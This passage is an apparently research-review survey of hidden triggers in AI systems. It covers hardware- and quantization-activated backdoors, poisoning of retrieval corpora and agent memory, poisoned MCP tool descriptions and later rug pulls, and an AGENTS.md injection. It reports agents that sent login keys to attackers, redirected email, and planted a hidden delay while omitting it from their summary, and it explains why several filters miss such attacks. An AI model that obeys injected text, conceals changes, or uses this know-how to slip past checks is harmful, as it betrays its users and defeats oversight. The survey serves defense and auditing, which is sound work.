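Two academic teams had already shown that hardware could serve as a trigger. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding is the more common source of differences in results between chips. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. In one of the paper's examples, the correct sum is exactly 1, but an A100 gives 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gives 0.99999905.

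Errors this small rarely matter, but they can change the result when an image classifier is almost undecided between two labels. Möller and colleagues altered classifiers so that one chosen image fell almost exactly on the boundary between two labels and received different labels on different processors. Across five NVIDIA setups and three types of classifier, this worked in about 94% or more of attempts for almost every pair of setups. The exception was an A100 paired with a virtual slice of another A100, which gave identical results for one type of classifier but different labels for the other two. An audit machine may therefore have to match the deployed one very closely, including how the operator divides up the chip.

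Running several inputs in one batch, which also changes the order of the calculations, stopped only some of these backdoors. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic left 10% to 25% of them active, and a single small training update on clean data left at most 6% active. However, each of these backdoors depended on one image in a delicate position, so a rule that a language model has learned for all its inputs may be much harder to remove.

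In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built a rule of that kind. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to identify the platform it was running on from its own rounding errors. Given the same requests, the model was about three times as likely to write code with security flaws on the target platform as on another. Its scores on two standard benchmarks were similar on both platforms. The method worked with processors from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Alibaba, and needed no trigger in the user's message.

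Training the rule made the difference between the platforms much larger. If $h(x; A)$ is the model's activation vector for input $x$ on platform $A$, the difference between two platforms is

$$\Delta(x) = h(x; A) - h(x; B)$$

In an ordinary model, $\Delta$ is usually tiny but not zero. Loose and colleagues had to enlarge it before the later layers could use it. An auditor could therefore run the same prompts on both platforms and look for an unusually large difference, even without knowing what the hidden behavior is. But the test would have to include the platform the attacker targeted, and an attacker might need only a smaller difference.

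Compressing a model can also activate a hidden rule. Quantization rounds the weights themselves to store them in fewer bits, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) trained three language models to behave normally at full precision and misbehave after conversion to any of nine GGUF formats. Misbehavior rates in the two versions differed by 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

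Compressing a model changes its weights, so the compressed file's hash never matches the original's, and a mismatch is not evidence of an attack. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who uploads only the full-precision model and has no control over it afterwards. Users activate the hidden behavior when they compress the model. An auditor can catch this by testing the compressed version. But publishers typically release only full-precision weights, and Fogel and colleagues note that volunteers make most of the GGUF files that people run, so an audit of the publisher's release often covers a different file from the one in use.

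## Experiments with retrieved documents and agent memory

An unaltered model can also get a hidden rule from a document that the system retrieves or from a note that an agent saved weeks earlier. Both are ordinary, readable text, but they are often absent from the prompt when an auditor examines it.

### How a search acts as a trigger

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, to give a model documents that weren't in its training data. An encoder, usually a small separate model, turns every passage in the corpus into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. The similarity between a question $Q$ and a passage $P$ is

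$$S(Q,P) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(P)\big)$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and passages, and sim is a measure such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The model reads only the $k$ passages with the highest scores, and $k$ is often 5.

A planted passage therefore reaches the model only if

$$S(Q,P) > S_k(Q)$$

where $S_k(Q)$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other passages. This inequality works as the trigger. If somebody adds an article praising one hotel chain in Lisbon to a travel assistant's corpus, questions about Oslo get the same answers as before.

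The score the article has to beat depends on the other documents. If the operator adds several good guides to Lisbon, the article may drop out of the results, and if someone later deletes the guides, it may return. An auditor who tests an older or smaller copy of the corpus may therefore see different answers from those customers get. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures retrieval separately, because a planted document can push genuine evidence out of the prompt before the model reads anything.

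### The first demonstrations

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false answers in three public collections. Two were from Wikipedia, with 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages, and one was from the wider web, with 8.8 million. For each of 100 questions per collection, they chose a wrong answer and added five short passages supporting it. In their running example, the planted answer to who runs OpenAI is Tim Cook. In the harder version of the test, the simulated attacker could not see the collection, the encoders or the model.

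With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. The test conditions help explain these high rates. The team planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five. Planted passages made up 89% to 100% of those retrieved, so the model had little or no genuine text to compare them with.

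Two comparisons separate the effect of the search from the effect of the content. When passages that matched the question but supported no false answer filled all the search results, the system gave the chosen false answer only 2% to 6% of the time. False text that the team had not adapted to the search filled about half of the results from the smallest collection, but still produced the chosen answer on 69% of the questions. An ordinary misleading article may therefore be enough to produce a false answer, without any technical trick that an auditor could notice.

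Later attacks needed fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports success with a single planted text per question. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues compared 13 attacks on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions. The attacks did much worse on the expanded versions, so the early success rates probably overstate how well the attacks would work on many real systems. But more elaborate designs, including agents and systems that search in several rounds, were still vulnerable.

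In *PoisonedRAG*, anyone who asks a targeted question activates the planted text. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) used a secret phrase instead. The agents it tested stored past requests with their solutions and retrieved the most similar ones as examples to follow. The researchers chose the phrase so that any request containing it would map to an otherwise empty region of the vector space, close to the planted records. Requests without the phrase retrieved genuine records.

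| Agent | Size of the store | Planted records |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 23,000 past experiences | 20 |
| Question answering | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 |
| Health records | 700 past experiences | 2 |

When the phrase was present, the agents retrieved only planted records in 81% of tests, and the harmful outcome followed in 63%. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than 1 percentage point on average, so a test of normal performance would not have raised suspicion.

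The 63% probably overstates the effect of the planted records. In one setup of the health-record agent, a rival attack filled the results with planted records in only 9% of tests, but its success rate on the final outcome was still 46%. Some of those outcomes must have come from ordinary errors or from mixtures of genuine and planted records. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could write directly to the store and get the phrase into a user's request, which would be hard to do in practice.

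### Filters for planted passages

An operator can scan a whole corpus in advance, but genuine documents far outnumber planted ones. If a collection of 2.7 million passages contained five planted ones, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of genuine passages would produce about 27,000 false alarms.

Most published filters check only the passages that the search returns, and published results for many of them show near-perfect detection. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examined 21 evaluations of such defenses. In at least 13, the planted passages had a superficial feature that made them easier to detect and that a real attacker might not include. When Kumar and Sahaym removed one such feature from PoisonedRAG's passages, the search still returned 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

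Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report a false-alarm rate for the setting in which the filter would run. Without that rate, readers can miss a serious problem. In Kumar and Sahaym's test, a method that looks for contradictions between passages rejected 42% of genuine documents.

A filter can also rank passages well but fail because of where its threshold is set. Kumar and Sahaym built a detector that caught every planted passage in a medical collection. After they changed the form of the planted passages, it missed 99% of them, although it still ranked them well above most genuine text. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false alarms cut the misses to 32%. Operators therefore have to recheck the threshold whenever the documents change. A filter's performance also depends on the subject of the documents. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) notes that a filter for unnatural text had limited success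 on technical documents.

Some defenses do not cover hidden triggers. *RAGuard* (2026) targets planted false facts and excludes backdoor triggers, embedded instructions and questions without a single right answer. It therefore would not cover a biased answer to a question such as which hotel is best. Other detectors, such as the one in *RevPRAG* (2024), examine the model's activations while it answers.

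### From a wrong answer back to its source

Finding a planted passage is much easier once a user has reported a wrong answer, because the investigator then knows a question that triggers it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, built a tracing method called RAGOrigin that works in three steps:

1. The program ranks the corpus by similarity to the question and gives the model one group of passages at a time, starting with the closest. If a group makes the model repeat the wrong answer, it may contain planted text. The program stops when half of the groups so far have failed to reproduce the answer, which usually leaves a few dozen candidates.
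2. It gives each candidate a responsibility score based on three measurements.
3. It divides the candidates into two clusters by score and blames the cluster with the higher average.

The score for a candidate $u$ is

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

$ES$ is the similarity between the candidate's vector and the question's. $SC$ measures how well a second language model can predict the question from the candidate. $GC$ measures how likely the wrong answer becomes when the model reads only that candidate. The bars mean the program has put all three on a common scale.

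Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks on five collections, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. The method flagged at most 3% of genuine candidates, or about one passage when there are only a few dozen candidates, and missed almost none of the planted ones. After the team deleted the flagged passages, the attacks worked at most 1% of the time. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

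An earlier method, RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), did much worse on some attacks. It repeatedly retrieves passages for the reported question and has a language model check them until no suspicious ones remain among the top results. In Zhang's tests, four of the nine attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the team deleted everything RAGForensics had flagged. The planted passages contained instructions that also misled the checking model. An auditor who uses an AI system to read a suspicious corpus takes the same risk.

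*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the trace to the exact characters within a passage. This could help if somebody has changed one sentence of a long, otherwise sound article.

However, tracing starts only when somebody reports a problem, and a traveler who gets a decent hotel has no reason to complain. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on errors caused by planted text. The clustering step always produces two groups, so after an ordinary mistake by the model, the method could wrongly flag genuine passages.

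### Records that an agent writes itself

The documents in a corpus usually come from other people, whereas an agent writes its own memory. It often draws on emails, web pages and tool results that outsiders control, so an attacker can influence the memory without access to the store. The agent may shorten what it read, merge it with older notes or record it as the user's preference.

An attack on memory has three stages. In the writing stage, the agent comes across planted text during an ordinary task and saves some version of it. In the dormant stage, the saved text stays in memory without affecting what the agent does. In the retrieval stage, a later request brings the text back into the prompt, and the agent may act on it. For example, an attacker sends an email with a false new address for a colleague, and the agent saves the change. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to write to the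 colleague, and the message goes to the attacker. By then the user may have deleted the original email.

In June 2026 Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, described four channels through which text gets into memory:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent decides that the text qualifies.
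- The conversation ends or becomes too long, and the agent saves a summary that includes the text.
- The agent completes a task and turns the steps into a reusable skill.

They also list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or track where each piece of text came from. Two are in the prompts, where the rules about what to save are vague and the instructions for summarizing don't separate trusted from untrusted sources. The other five are in the surrounding system. For example, nothing checks a record before it enters the store, and an agent that refines its own skills can build further steps around a planted one.

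The team's benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes. The researchers ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the planted instruction had reached the agent's memory. If it had, they started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent acted on the instruction. The "acted on" figures in the table are shares of the cases in which the agent had stored the instruction.

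| How the planted text gets into memory | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for a routine reply from the user | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition that makes a summary include it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact or policy | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
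| Extra step in a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Planted text changed later behavior in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes, based on multiplying the two rates and averaging over the classes. Hermes saves information more readily, and its harness puts stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

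An auditor could therefore find a planted note on Hermes by reading a single logged prompt, but on OpenClaw the note would appear only in sessions where the agent had searched for something related.

Dash and colleagues used only one model. For emails, web pages and Slack messages, they put the planted text directly in the prompt and labeled it as external data. Rates in real products could be quite different.

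### Why prompt-injection filters miss planted memories

Dash's team also tried four defenses against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to look for malicious instructions. It caught 68% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Two of the others flagged about half of the harmless texts.

PromptArmor caught 84% of the texts with recognizable commands or similar signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, precedents or procedures. Adapting it to memory attacks lowered its overall detection rate to 62%. Filters like PromptArmor check for commands to the agent, but a false company policy can be written just like a real one.

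*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) reports an even larger gap. The researchers simulated an office assistant with a five-day history of emails, meetings and calendar entries, then sent it a malicious email or calendar invitation. They ran 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four language models.

The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of the tests and later acted on it in about 60%. ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks instead of facts, was the least vulnerable design, with rates of 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues think this agent treats a memory as an example rather than an authority. But the same agent followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time, so resistance to one attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

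The filter PromptArmor, run here with a GPT model, detected 85% of the planted messages that gave orders and 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Another filter, DataFilter, detected none of either kind.

### What happens to a record after the agent saves it

MPBench and the office study check whether a planted record affects a later request. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) follows such records through long series of tasks. Its benchmark has 155 series, some with up to 60 sessions, set in office work, travel, banking and Slack. The researchers added malicious text to one tool result, normally in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks.

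They compared five memory systems. The table gives results for the 93 series that stayed within one setting, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. The last column shows results when another model had tuned the planted text to each memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Text saved | Text returned in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Series affected | Series affected with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
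| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | Memory in several tiers | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% | 67% |

Four of the five systems saved the text almost every time, so the large differences between them arose after the text was saved. In one banking example, Graphiti's store contained the planted text word for word, but the facts its search returned did not include it. Somebody would have found the text by reading the store but not by reading that session's prompt.

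Yang and colleagues also distinguish persistence, where the original entry comes back in a later session, from propagation, where the agent writes the planted content into new entries. Propagation can happen, for instance, when the agent acts on the instruction and then saves an account of what it did. With tuned text, such copies were present in 37% to 63% of the sessions in which planted content came back, depending on the memory system. In those sessions, deleting only the original entry would have left the copies in place.

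The attack was weaker when the team gave some agents a history of around 50 harmless conversations before the tasks began, which meant the planted text had to compete with many more records. It affected no later tasks with Letta and 5.3% with Memora, the highest rate. Even so, it affected at least one task in 45% of the series with Memora. An auditor who tried a single later task would usually see nothing wrong, even though the agent might well misbehave on another.

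The danger didn't reliably fade with time. In series that mixed the four settings without the added history, the share of affected tasks fell for four systems, but for Letta it stayed at around 15%, even more than 30 sessions after the planted text arrived.

### Inspecting a corpus and inspecting a memory

A corpus may hold millions of passages, but the operator can save versions of it and compare each one with the last approved version. An auditor can also use the system's own search. To check for biased hotel advice in 5,000 cities, with one question per city and five results per question, the auditor would read at most 25,000 passages, many of them unchanged since the previous audit.

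This approach wouldn't find records like AgentPoison's, which ordinary questions don't retrieve. An auditor with access to the vectors could instead look for groups of records whose vectors are far from those of any normal request. That seems promising because the attack depends on such a group, but Chen's team didn't test it.

An agent's memory is often small enough to read in full, but every user has a different one, and it can change after each session. An operator with a million customers would have a million memories to check, many containing private information. Users can judge some notes better than the operator can, such as a saved preference for a hotel chain, but most users have little reason to look, and they may not recognize a false office procedure.

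**Provenance labels** record where each entry came from. In the office study, Torres and colleagues tested several policies for deciding what an agent may save. One has a language model rate each candidate from 0 to 1 on four points and combines the ratings:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t\,(1-o)$$

$U$ is the entry's usefulness, based on its likely future use $u$ and its reliability $r$. $V$ is the danger the entry poses. The type $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin $o$ is 1 for the user's own statement and 0.2 for an untrusted email. The agent saves the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

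The formula blocks instructions from strangers, for which $V$ is 0.8. But contact details never score above 0.1, so the email about a colleague's new address would pass the danger test regardless of its source. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, this policy still let in at least 70% of the planted messages that contained no instructions.

A stricter policy uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs of manipulation in the first model's ratings. It cut the share to 15% on average for three of the models, but the small Llama model applied the checklist poorly and let in 77%. Adding a check on every record the agent retrieves brought the attack's overall success rate below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. The agents' answers to ordinary questions became only slightly worse. These results are encouraging, but the simulated attackers didn't know about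 the defense.

It is probably safer for the harness to label text with its source on arrival than for a model to work out the source later. The label also has to stay attached when text is summarized or merged. If an agent combines a user's request and a stranger's email into one note, the cautious choice is to give the whole note the email's level of trust. Correctly labeled text can still be false. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and passages from those pages would be correctly labeled "Wikipedia".

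**Write approval** would require a person to confirm each new record before the agent saves it. None of the three memory studies tested this. It should work best for rare and consequential changes, such as a new skill or a new payment address. If the agent saves something after every session, users will probably start approving records without reading them. The approval request also needs to show the record's source, because a changed payment address looks much more suspicious when users can see that it came from an unknown sender.

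**Rebuilding from logs** is an option once somebody has found a planted record. Yang and colleagues write the memory after session $t$ as

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the transcript of the session and $U$ now stands for everything the memory system does when it saves. An operator could start from the last clean version, remove the planted text from the transcript in which it arrived, and run $U$ again on that session and all later ones.

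But the later transcripts may be contaminated too. If the agent acted on the planted rule in session 9, that session's transcript records the action, and replaying it can put the rule back into memory. With A-MEM, planted text came back in about 90% of later sessions, so almost every later transcript would need checking. Restoring the clean version and replaying only the user's statements would be safer, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned from other sources. Both methods require old versions of the memory, session logs and a reliable date for the first planted record. Torres's team restored a clean memory before each scenario without difficulty, but they knew exactly when the attack had begun.

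## Experiments with tool definitions and instruction files

An agent's prompt also contains text from the makers of its tools. Agents commonly get this text through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside software. The tool definitions reach the model in three steps:

1. The user connects a server, a program that offers one or more tools, such as one for sending email.
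2. The harness requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format that lists the arguments the tool accepts.
3. The harness puts these definitions into the model's prompt, usually word for word, before the user has asked for anything.

The standard recommends that applications show users which tools the model can see and let them refuse calls, but it doesn't require any particular interface. Many applications show only a short label for each tool, while the model reads the full text.

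### The first report of poisoned descriptions

For *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), the security company Invariant Labs built a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read the user's private login keys and pass them along in an extra argument. Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed these instructions when a user asked it to add two numbers. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog hid the argument that contained the keys.

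In a second experiment, the company connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with an email tool and a malicious one with the adding tool. This time the adding tool's description contained an instruction to send every email to the attacker's address. Cursor did so even when the user named a different recipient. The model reads all the definitions together, and nothing prevents one tool's description from affecting how the model uses another tool.

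The trigger here is a request to send an email, and the implant is in a tool that never runs. The log shows only a call to the trusted email tool, with the wrong address. An auditor would find nothing wrong by testing the email server by itself or by examining the model's weights.

### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this on a larger scale in *MCPTox*. They took 45 real servers with 353 tools and wrote 1,348 test cases, each adding a poisoned tool to a server's list. An attack counted as successful if the model called one of the legitimate tools to do the harm. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time with the most vulnerable model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model explicitly refused in fewer than 3% of cases.

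Rules that changed one argument of a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, worked most often, at 46.7% of the time. Rules that added an action unrelated to what the user was doing worked 26.7% of the time.

Malicious instructions in tool descriptions seem to work better when they specify when to act. MCPTox also tested instructions from an older benchmark, moving them from tool results into tool descriptions. With one Qwen model, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own cases. MCPTox attributes the low rate to the older instructions not specifying when to act, so that the model treated them as background. If that is right, a poisoned description practically has to contain a trigger to work, and a reader can look for that trigger.

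MCPTox recorded only which calls the models requested. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran the calls and set up a server to record any stolen data. In July 2026 they tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in 12 setups. Eleven setups used frameworks (libraries for building harnesses), and one called the model directly. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the valid runs. The planted secret reached the server in only about 3% of runs. That figure understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the model called a dummy tool that couldn't send anything.

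The rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro. The three newest Claude models in the later test were all below 2%, although Wang's team had concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 10 times, but in four of those cases it identified the attack as a prompt injection and still carried it out.

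These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later study. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its tasks without an attack, so some models may have scored low because they rarely used the tools successfully. Their scenarios also build on published attacks, which newer models may have seen in training.

The frameworks made less difference than the models. Nine of the 12 setups had overall rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios. None of the frameworks checked what the descriptions contained, which in practice leaves the checking to whoever connects the tool. The team filed five reports with four organizations, which rejected them all. LangChain's maintainers said their library is meant to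 pass the information on unchanged, and Microsoft said its documentation already describes MCP servers as trusted.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, concluded instead that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. They compared seven finished applications, all but one running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that security differed even among those running the same model. But they hardly varied the model, so their test can't support that conclusion. The two studies are compatible, since finished applications can add checks and dialogs that the underlying libraries lack. Even so, five of the seven applications didn't check tool definitions before giving them to the model.

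### Definitions that change after approval

Reading every tool definition at installation shows only what the server sent that day. Invariant Labs warned that a server can change a description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious server offered a harmless description at installation, then replaced it after the second use with one that made the agent leak the user's WhatsApp messages.

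Under the standard, a server that supports change notices should announce a new list of tools, but the rules on tools don't require the user to approve it. Since July 2026, clients can also reuse a list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which delays some changes but doesn't add a review.

An auditor may also see different tool definitions from those a customer sees. The standard lets a server vary its list of tools based on the requesting account's permissions, and a malicious server could vary it for any reason. The most reliable evidence is therefore a copy of the definitions from the customer's own session.

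Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, checked what eight products do when an approved tool starts accepting more kinds of input. They ran some of the products and relied on source code or documentation for the others. None of the six whose behavior they could determine required a new approval. VS Code, for example, attaches the approval to an identifier based on the tool's name, so the approval survives the change.

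### Pinning, approval, signatures and scans

The simplest remedy is pinning. The client stores a hash of the definition $D$ that the user approved and blocks the tool if

$$h(D_{\text{now}}) \neq h(D_{\text{approved}})$$

until somebody approves the new version. This catches every change to the text, including harmless ones. To measure the cost, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 public servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and counted how often each of several rules would have required a new approval for an existing tool.

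Their own rule requires one only if the new input format might allow something that the old one didn't. It accepts a change without asking if

$$\pi_K[S'] \subseteq \pi_K[S]$$

where $[S]$ is the set of inputs that the old format accepts, $[S']$ is the same for the new format, and $\pi_K$ keeps only the arguments that could affect what the tool is allowed to do. By default, this means all of them. In one real update, a tool that runs commands gained an argument for choosing the command interpreter. Old calls still worked, so a check for compatibility would have accepted the update, but the agent could now run commands in ways the user hadn't approved.

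| Rule for renewed approval | Approvals needed | Changes that pass without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | None in the text |
| Any change to the input format | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| Only changes that break old calls | 617 | New descriptions and most added powers |
| Only changes that may add powers (SchemaCaps) | 645 | New descriptions and narrower input formats |

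SchemaCaps needs about a third as many approvals as full pinning, but it ignores descriptions, which contained most of the poisoned instructions in these experiments. The client has to pin descriptions too to guard against hidden triggers. The scanner mcp-scan pinned only descriptions, so it missed changes to the input format, and its developers later removed the pinning.

Full pinning may be more practical than it looks from the total. The official servers needed 109 approvals over 337 updates, or about one for every three updates. Popular third-party servers needed 1,895 over 228 updates, more than eight per update, but a client could show all the changes from one update together. Getting people to read the changes is harder. Ameur and colleagues worry that even 645 requests would lead users to approve without looking. Huang and colleagues found that some dialogs showed a call's full arguments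 only if the user scrolled sideways. Dialogs for approving individual calls also don't show the description that led to the call.

If tool definitions are signed, a client can check who published a definition and whether anyone else has altered it. Ameur and colleagues describe a proposal called ETDI, in which publishers sign each version of a definition and users approve each new version. The NSA recommends signing MCP messages as well. But a malicious publisher can also sign a poisoned description, so signatures mainly help to guard against outsiders and to trace the source afterwards.

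Shaikh and Montaruli built an automated scanner that flags tool descriptions that are unusually long, contain encoded text, or include commands mentioning other tools or web addresses. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. A company with 100 tools would therefore have about seven false alarms, which a person could easily check. The 25 missed attacks are a much bigger problem. Some were outside the description, and others read like policies rather than commands, as did many of the planted memories that PromptArmor missed.

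Even a perfect record of a tool's definition doesn't cover the program behind it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven began to respond differently, although the team had pinned their versions. Such changes can have innocent causes, but a hash of the definition would have missed all seven. ProbeID stores a tool's answers when somebody first approves the tool, then compares later answers with them. In simulated replacements of ten tools, it reliably rejected eight when it used enough test inputs. It always accepted the other two, because none of its test inputs triggered the changed behavior. It would also miss a tool that secretly copied data elsewhere while returning normal answers.

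### Project instruction files and skills

Coding agents also read a project's instruction files. Codex, for example, looks for files named AGENTS.md, which normally explain the project's conventions. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers used such a file to plant a rule. They wrote a malicious software library and included it in a small test project. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting the program prints. While Codex worked on this, the build step ran the library, which checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, created an AGENTS.md file.

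The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to any program written in Go and to hide the change. Codex read the file and added the delay, along with a comment asking AI systems not to mention it. The automatic summary of the change left out the delay, but anyone who read the changed code could have seen it. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work.

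NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI in July 2025. In August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significant risk beyond that of a malicious library, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because someone who can run code in a project can already do a lot of damage.

The attack does make auditing harder, though, because the library created the instruction file during the build, so the file wasn't in the project's stored code. A developer who ran the same library outside Codex would never have seen it. An auditor has to check the files present when the agent starts work, or set an alert for new and changed instruction files, as NVIDIA recommends. Pinning the library's version helps only if that version is clean.

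Skills need similar checks. The harness at first loads only a skill's name and short description, so a logged prompt may not include the rest. The hash and the review should therefore cover the whole skill. Some agents also rewrite their own skills, so a skill would often stop matching its pinned hash for legitimate reasons.

### What reading the text can settle

Tool definitions are much easier to review than weights or a large document collection. The servers in MCPTox had about eight tools each, so one person could read every definition in a typical setup. They could check whether a description mentions other tools, private files or outside addresses, and compare it with the approved copy to see whether anything has changed.

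An auditor can't tell by reading ambiguous wording what a model will do with it. Six of the nine harmless descriptions that Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged included an instruction to use a related tool instead, which is ordinary advice but closely resembles an attack. If a hotel-search tool's description called one chain the best choice for families in Lisbon, one model might treat this as advertising and another as an instruction. The harness can matter too, since Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine setups with similar overall rates. The auditor would have to run the same requests with and without such a sentence, using the customer's model, harness and other connected tools, to find out what it does.

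## Experiments that compare or combine placements

The earlier experiments used different models, tasks and attack designs, so comparing their success rates can't show whether, for example, poisoning an agent's memory works better than tampering with its tools. In January 2026 Feng and colleagues published BackdoorAgent to compare attacks under the same conditions. Their software runs an agent, lets researchers tamper with one stage of its work at a time, and logs every plan, retrieved passage and tool result.

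The experiments covered seven attacks. Two alter the agent's planning, and two alter the results it gets from tools or the environment. The other three, which include PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, alter what the agent retrieves from a memory or document store. The agents answered questions, wrote code, shopped on websites and made driving decisions. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as buying the wrong item or stopping the car suddenly.

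On two small GPT models, the planning attack succeeded an average of 43.58% of the time, the memory attacks 77.97% and the tool attacks 60.28%, excluding web tasks. These figures are attack success rates, although the paper's summary describes them as how often triggers persisted. Memory attacks also had the highest average success rate for Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, though for Qwen they led tool attacks by only 1 percentage point. For DeepSeek models, tool attacks were slightly ahead.

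### No stage is always the weakest

The averages do not show the large reversals between tasks. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It omits BadAgent, the second planning attack, which the team ran only on open models.

| Attack | Stage | Code | Questions | Driving | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | Planning | 1.0 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 97.4 |
| PoisonedRAG | Memory | 80.1 | 67.4 | 37.8 | 0 |
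| TrojanRAG | Memory | 80.3 | 20.2 | 53.7 | 0 |
| AgentPoison | Memory | 86.5 | 28.5 | 39.0 | 0 |
| AdvAgent | Tools | 27.3 | 25.5 | 17.1 | 0 |
| DemonAgent | Tools | 4.8 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 0 |

Including the web tasks would have raised the average success rate of planning attacks on Claude from about 10% to 32%. Results on the web tasks also depend heavily on the model. BadChain never worked on GPT-4o-mini, while five of the six attacks worked on Gemini 3 Flash more than 86% of the time. When two open Qwen models answered questions, AdvAgent succeeded in over 91% of tests and no memory attack reached 37%. A low average success rate for attacks on one part of the system is therefore not enough reason for an auditor to skip that part.

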